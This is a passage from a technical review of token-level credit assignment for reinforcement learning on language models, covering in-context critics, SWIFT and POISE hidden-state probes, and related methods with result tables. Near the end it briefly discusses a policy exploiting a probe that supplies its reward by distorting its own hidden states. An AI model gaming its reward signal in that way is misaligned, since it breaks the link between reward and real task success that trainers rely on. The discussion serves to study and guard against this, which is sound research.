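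Blurring is a more likely explanation for the weak result at λ = 0.99 than the one Manvi and colleagues give, which is that the weights then depend mostly on the final reward. A drop in value at one wrong token also lowers the weights of the hundred or so tokens before it, most of which did no harm. Their explanation holds for short answers, but a change in value 100 tokens later counts for 37%, and one 1,000 tokens later for only 0.004%. In an answer of several thousand tokens, most weights would therefore reflect the changes in value over the next few hundred tokens and hardly involve the final reward.

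Counting only the 1,024 answers also makes the comparison with GRPO look more equal than it is. ICVL's critic had already trained on a large collection of earlier answers, and it needs other answers as context for each one it scores. Finding problems that the model solves only some of the time also takes several answers per problem. The ordinary critic trained on the same collection, but the only baseline that trained the policy itself on it was rejection fine-tuning, which imitates the model's own correct answers. That policy reached 13.0% on AIME. Running GRPO on the whole collection would be a fairer test.

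The experiments cover one small model, one subject and rewards of 0 or 1, and the critic stayed fixed while the policy learned. Processing the context also takes a lot of compute, since thirty-two answers at the maximum length would take up about a million tokens.

### What a small head would have to infer

A linear head on a frozen language model has the same task as the ordinary critic in these experiments, but only a few thousand trainable weights. The hidden state is computed from the prefix alone, so it can't contain any information about the score that the prefix lacks. The ordinary critic had the same prefix as input and could adjust all 1.7 billion of its parameters, but its values were still too poor to use at λ = 0. A linear head trained on the same targets is unlikely to do better on such problems.

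Knowing the scoring rule is only part of what a critic needs to predict the final reward. When the critic could see the correct final answer, its correlation with ICVL rose from 0.569 to 0.704, about a third of the way to a perfect correlation. Much of the remaining gap presumably depends on what the policy will do next. OptAGAN's value head had an easier task in this respect, because BLEU-1 mostly counts common words and the captions were only about ten words long.

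One possible advantage of a small head is that it uses the policy's own hidden states, which may already reflect what the policy is about to write. A separate critic would have to learn this from examples. The POISE paper compares its method, which reads values from the policy's hidden states, with a token-level critic.

A small head could also use a low-compute version of the in-context method. A designer could add a single number to the head's inputs, the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, without breaking the independence condition. The head would then no longer have to estimate how hard the problem is, but it would still have to detect from the hidden states where an answer went wrong.

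## SWIFT and POISE: small probes on a language model's hidden states

A small head on a language model's hidden states can assign useful credit only if those states carry information about how well the text will score. Two recent systems extract that information with a linear probe, a small model that outputs a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIFT, which gives every token a reward but uses the rewards only to choose among finished answers. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which uses a probe to help train a policy, but the probe outputs only one number per text. OptAGAN had earlier given each token a reward and trained a policy on those rewards.

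### What hidden states reveal about success

Guo and colleagues first tested whether hidden states reflect correctness. They took answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to problems from MATH, averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each answer, and fitted a linear classifier to 3,000 cases. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers about 80% of the time, and this held for hidden states from every layer of the model. Llama solves about 47% of these problems, so always guessing "incorrect" would be right about 53% of the time. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from hidden states reflecting how hard a problem is rather than whether the answer contains a mistake.

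*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) measures how well a probe can predict success before the model has written anything. The probe is a two-layer network, and the paper reports the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Predicting from the question's length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model this beat the probe on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the probe mostly reached above 0.8.

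They also found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state were enough for these predictions. Setting that 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer. Zeroing randomly chosen numbers instead left accuracy at 74.6%. The model evidently needs these numbers, but that doesn't prove it uses them to represent expected success. Xu and colleagues point out that the numbers may overlap with unusually large entries of the hidden state, and that removing those entries could disrupt many kinds of computation.

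### SWIFT: a reward and a gate for every token

SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $h_t$ and computes two weighted sums from it. One is the token reward $r_t$. The other passes through the function $\sigma$, which puts it between 0 and 1, and becomes the gate $g_t$:

$$r_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad g_t = \sigma(u \cdot h_t + c)$$

The score of the text is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates:

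$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $h_t$ joins 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so the two sums need about 270,000 weights. The reward models Guo and colleagues used for comparison have 6.7 billion to 13 billion weights.

The training answers are labelled correct or incorrect, and $\sigma(R)$ is the predicted probability that an answer is correct. The loss is cross-entropy, as for the in-context critic: $-\log \sigma(R)$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-\sigma(R))$ for an incorrect one.

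Take the answer from the previous section in which a model calculates 6 × 7, writes "48", corrects itself and ends with "42". With invented outputs:

| Token | Gate | Token reward | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 42 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| End | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The gates add up to 1, so the score is the sum of the last column, 2.8, and the predicted probability is 94%. As in OptAGAN, the shares add up to the score and the label applies only to the whole text. But OptAGAN's loss pushes every token's output equally, while the loss here pushes each token's reward in proportion to its gate, so the end token's reward gets five times the push that the reward for "48" gets.

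The gates learn too. The derivative of the score with respect to a gate is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial g_t} = \frac{r_t - R}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

If the answer is correct, training raises the gates of "42" and the end token, whose rewards are above 2.8, and lowers the other two gates. Weight therefore moves toward tokens whose rewards already favor the right verdict. It can collect on the last few tokens, which is the same last-token solution that perfectly fits a sum of token rewards.

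### Choosing among finished answers

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to a question and a reward model picks one. Guo and colleagues trained a separate SWIFT probe for each of three language models on each dataset. They trained each probe on 6,000 questions with eight answers each and tested it on 500 other questions. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, averaged over the three models and over 4, 16 and 64 answers per question. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the reward models, Eurus-7B, on the same answers as SWIFT, and the table includes both versions.

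| Dataset | Best ready-made reward model | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

Without any selection, the three models averaged 45.7% on MATH. The comparison with ready-made reward models gives SWIFT an advantage, because SWIFT trained on each model's own answers to the same kind of question. The fine-tuned Eurus-7B is a fairer comparison, and SWIFT's lead over it ranges from 0.6 points on GSM8K to 8.0 on code. But the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, so more thorough fine-tuning might have improved Eurus-7B's results.

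Removing the gate and giving all token rewards equal weight in the average lowered the result on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, using four layers instead of all layers made almost no difference (74.5% against 74.6% over the three mathematics datasets).

Guo and colleagues also trained SWIFT on logits alone, for language models whose hidden states are secret. This version reached 52.8% on MATH, 4.7 points below the version trained on hidden states. Logits are weighted sums of the numbers in the last hidden state, so a linear probe on them can compute the same things as a linear head on that state. The gap therefore suggests that earlier layers hold useful information that heads like OptAGAN's miss because they use only the last hidden state, although the two versions may also differ in how easily they train.

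### Where SWIFT puts the credit

The evidence about SWIFT's token rewards consists of nine example answers in which Guo and colleagues highlight the tokens with the ten highest and ten lowest products of gate and reward. These are mostly digits, mathematical symbols, the word "boxed" that introduces the final answer, and the end token. Such tokens get high values in correct answers and low values in incorrect ones.

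In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. Llama-3.2-3B called the amount of white fibre $x$ instead of working out that it is 1, and answered 2 + 0.5$x$ instead of 3. In the final boxed answer, SWIFT gave "x" a value of −12.63 and "2" a value of −8.06, and it gave the end token −5.31. The lowest value where the wrong formula first appeared was −0.15. SWIFT detected the bad answer, but it mainly penalised the tokens that repeated the mistake, with almost no penalty where the mistake was first made.

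That does no harm in best-of-N sampling, which needs only the total. Guo and colleagues did not compare the token rewards with known errors or train a policy on them. Training on the shares would also have the same problem as ABC, because each share is divided by the sum of all gates, so the ending changes the credit of earlier tokens.

### POISE: a baseline without a large group

POISE addresses a cost of the group averages in GRPO. Larger groups give better baselines, but if each training step has a fixed number of answers, they leave room for fewer prompts. With $B$ answers in total and $m$ per prompt, Choi and colleagues show that the noise in the gradient is

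$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ comes from differences between answers to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ from differences between prompts. Suppose $\Sigma_w$ is 4, $\Sigma_b$ is 1 and $B$ is 512. Eight answers per prompt then give a noise of 12/512, and two answers give 6/512. The formula assumes an equally good baseline in both cases, so small groups pay off only if the baseline can come from somewhere else.

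In POISE, it comes from a linear probe on the policy. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs. All but three are hidden states of layer 19, averaged once over the last ten tokens of the prompt and once over the last ten tokens of the reasoning. The other three are the average entropy over the whole text, the reasoning and the final answer.

The probe predicts the average reward for the prompt, which is the value before the first token. Every token of an answer gets the same weight, the answer's reward minus this prediction.

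### Why each baseline comes from the other answer

A probe that takes the finished reasoning as input would violate the independence condition for baselines if it supplied the baseline for that same answer. POISE therefore samples two answers per prompt and exchanges their predictions. With $f$ for the probe and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ for the inputs from the two answers, the weights are

$$A_1 = R_1 - f(\phi_2), \qquad A_2 = R_2 - f(\phi_1).$$

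The policy writes the two answers independently, so the prediction from one can't depend on which tokens it chose in the other.

Suppose instead that each answer supplied its own baseline. The probe has learned that confident answers usually come from easy prompts, so it predicts 0.7 after a confident answer and 0.3 after a hesitant one. If both answers are correct, the confident one gets a weight of 0.3 and the hesitant one 0.7. If both are wrong, the confident one gets −0.7 and the hesitant one −0.3. The hesitant answer gets the higher weight in both cases, so the policy would learn to write hesitantly even on easy problems.

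Choi and colleagues tried this version on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B. Its average accuracy on seven sets of competition problems was 40.7%, compared with 50.1% for POISE and 25.8% before training. But this version used one answer per prompt, so the probe presumably also had to learn from that answer's own reward. A probe trained this way drifts toward returning the reward, so the exchange of baselines may not explain the whole difference.

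POISE's probe doesn't take the other answer's reward as an input, unlike the in-context critic of Manvi and colleagues. Adding that reward would also meet the condition.

### Keeping the probe current

The policy's hidden states and its success rate on a prompt both change during training, so POISE refits the probe at every step on the newest answers and a buffer of recent ones. Each example pairs the inputs from one answer with the reward of the other. The main experiments use three probes, one for mathematics, one for code and one for everything else. For the first 16 steps, while the buffer fills, each answer's baseline is the other answer's reward.

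The buffer holds 4,096 examples, and each step adds 512, so a single probe for all tasks would learn from about eight steps of training. Because the probe has more weights than the buffer has examples, it can fit individual rewards closely, even with a penalty on large weights to keep the solution stable. A new example pairs $\phi_2$ with $R_1$. If the probe learned from it before predicting $f(\phi_2)$, the baseline for the first answer, that baseline would depend on that answer's own reward. POISE therefore computes all baselines for a step before it updates the probe.

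Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues sampled eight answers to each validation prompt and compared the average reward with the prediction. Accuracy stayed stable while Qwen3-4B's average reward in training rose from about 0.45 to 0.65. They don't report results for a probe fitted only once, so it is unclear how much the constant refitting contributed.

### Accuracy against a critic of the policy's size

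Before using the probe in training, Choi and colleagues compared it with a critic that starts as a copy of the policy. Both learned from the same 4,096 examples. The table shows how well their predictions for new prompts correlated with the average reward of eight answers:

| Dataset | Critic, Qwen3-4B | Probe, Qwen3-4B | Critic, GPT-OSS-120B | Probe, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.495 | 0.661 |
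| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.384 | 0.609 | 0.531 | 0.806 |
| AceCoder (code) | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
| ToolDial (tool use) | 0.440 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| IF-RLVR (instructions) | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.341 | 0.671 |

Across four policies and five datasets, the probe had a higher correlation than the critic in 18 of 20 cases and a smaller average error in 16. But the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also had a complete answer to it. In a separate test on DAPO-Math, a probe given only the prompt's hidden states reached a correlation of 0.569, below the critic's 0.676. With the three entropy averages alone, the correlation was 0.780, and with the hidden states of the reasoning it was 0.821. So the large critic was probably the better predictor from the prompt alone, and most of the probe's advantage seems to come from having one of the policy's attempts at the problem.

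The critic may also have had too little data. Fitting four billion parameters to 4,096 examples is difficult, and a correlation of 0.056 on code looks more like failed training than a limit of critics in general.

### Training with POISE

For the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B on 92,000 problems from six areas, including mathematics, code and logic. They compared POISE with RLOO, which used the other answer's reward as the baseline, and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. These three had the same compute budget. A further comparison used PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy and the same number of answers per step. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks:

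| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The comparison with RLOO is the cleanest because only the baseline differs. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, RLOO's baseline, the other answer's reward, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This doubles the variance of the weights compared with an exact baseline of 0.5. Using the probe's smoother predictions instead improved results by 1.68 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.60 on OLMo-3-7B. It also lowered the estimated gradient noise throughout the Qwen3-4B run.

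POISE's lead over DAPO is less even across benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, nearly half of it comes from one code benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where POISE scored 35.1 and DAPO 24.7. DAPO scored slightly higher on both mathematics benchmarks.

PPO came closest to POISE. Choi and colleagues set λ to 1, so PPO's critic supplied only a baseline and the experiment doesn't test token credit. POISE's leads also depend on a few benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, its entire lead comes from the two logic benchmarks, where it averaged 22.3 and PPO 13.5; over the other 15, PPO was ahead by 0.2 points. On OLMo-3-7B, its whole lead comes from the two science benchmarks. There is one result per method, with no repeated runs to show how much the averages vary. POISE clearly saves the memory and computation that a second large model would need.

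### Layers and larger probes

The choice of layer hardly mattered. Choi and colleagues tested every second layer of Qwen3-4B from 1 to 35, and the correlation with the average reward stayed between 0.807 and 0.834, with layer 19 the highest. All of these probes also used the entropy inputs, which alone give a correlation of 0.780, so the test understates the difference between layers. Averaging over the last five tokens instead of ten lowered the correlation only to 0.822.

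Larger probes didn't help much either. Neural networks with one to nine hidden layers reached correlations between 0.754 and 0.814, below the linear probe's 0.834, though the best of them had a slightly smaller average error (0.117 against 0.124). With only a few thousand examples, the larger probes probably fit noise, and more data might favour them.

Training with a probe that used only the entropy inputs gave an average of 46.3% on the seven sets of competition problems. The average was 48.7% with only the reasoning's hidden states and 50.1% with all inputs. A probe that uses only the prompt needs no second answer, which leaves room for twice as many prompts, but training with it gave an average of 47.5%.

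### Frozen and moving hidden states

OptAGAN nominally keeps its decoder fixed except for the last layer, whereas POISE's probe has to adapt to a policy that changes throughout. How much accuracy a probe loses during training depends on how far the hidden states move.

A model's hidden states may change very little during reinforcement learning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning and finds a cosine of at least 0.9998 between their hidden states for the same prompt, which is an angle of at most about one degree. But a few large entries can keep the cosine high while smaller entries change, and a probe may depend on the smaller ones.

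A probe's accuracy also depends on which token's hidden state it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies probes that detect who wrote a text. Probes fitted before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, still worked afterwards on the text's own tokens. At the last position, where the model is about to answer, even newly fitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families. Neither study tests probes for expected reward, so both are only indirect evidence about value heads.

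A policy can also learn to exploit a probe that supplies its reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims, with a reward from probes that estimated whether each correction had succeeded. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model so that the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its hidden states. After 360 training steps, they used the probes to pick the best of 32 corrections, and the probes worked essentially as well on the trained policy's hidden states as on the frozen copy's. This doesn't show that it would have been safe to compute the reward from the policy's own hidden states during training.

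The frozen copy takes memory and an additional pass over each text. POISE needs it less, because the baseline comes from another answer and the policy gains nothing by distorting it. If a head supplies token rewards, though, the policy could raise its own reward by distorting the head's output.

Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, uses the movement itself as a token signal. The method applies to policies trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small set of added ones. Each token's weight is proportional to the distance between its hidden states with and without the additions:

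$$\alpha_t = \left\lVert h_t^{\text{adapted}} - h_t^{\text{base}} \right\rVert$$

ARCA needs no head. The distance shows where training has changed the model, but not whether a token helped or hurt, so the sign of the update still comes from the score of the whole text. In a small test on MATH with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ARCA was competitive with other token weightings. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) also trains no reward model, and derives credit for spans of text from distances between the policy's hidden states.

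### From one number per text to one per token

A linear probe can miss information that is present in the hidden state. Suppose one entry is +1 if the solution treats a number as even and −1 if it treats it as odd, and another entry uses the same code for whether the number is actually even or odd. The solution is right when the two entries agree. Each entry is +1 in half of the right cases and half of the wrong ones, so no weighted sum of them separates right from wrong, but a probe that can multiply them does so perfectly. A later layer of the language model may compute whether the entries agree, in which case a linear probe on that layer is enough. POISE's comparison of probe types doesn't show whether a linear probe is enough for token credit, because those probes predicted how hard a prompt is, which may be much easier to read from the hidden state.

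That target also limits what we can learn about individual tokens from POISE's accuracy. A probe that outputs the prompt's true success rate at every token of an answer would be perfectly accurate by POISE's measure but would give every token zero credit. The value networks in the VinePPO study came close to this pattern.

Reading POISE's probe at earlier tokens wouldn't solve the problem, because the probe is trained to predict the average reward of other answers to the prompt, regardless of whether the current answer has gone wrong. A token-level version would need to predict the current answer's own reward from each prefix, as a PPO critic does. Choi and colleagues leave token-level credit to future work. SWIFT's results are somewhat closer to what credit assignment needs, because best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same question, so knowing the question's difficulty doesn't help.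 But the robe example shows that a probe can score an answer accurately while assigning the credit to the wrong part of it.

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe on a more suitable target. They divided answers into paragraphs, sampled several completions after each one to estimate the chance of success, and trained the probe to predict how that estimate changed from one paragraph to the next. They kept only paragraphs that changed the estimate by more than 0.3, both in training and when measuring the probe's accuracy. This filter removes much of the sampling noise, but it means the measured accuracy doesn't show whether the probe gives no credit to paragraphs that made no difference.

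The probe was then used to guide a search. At the end of each paragraph, the language model wrote four candidates for the next one, and the probe chose among them. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% when the model rated its own candidates. The gain over a random choice was about 8 points for two of the models and 2.3 for the third. The probe on hidden states therefore helped tell better steps from worse ones. However, it scored paragraphs rather than tokens, and its training labels came from sampled completions, which take the computation a small head is supposed to avoid.
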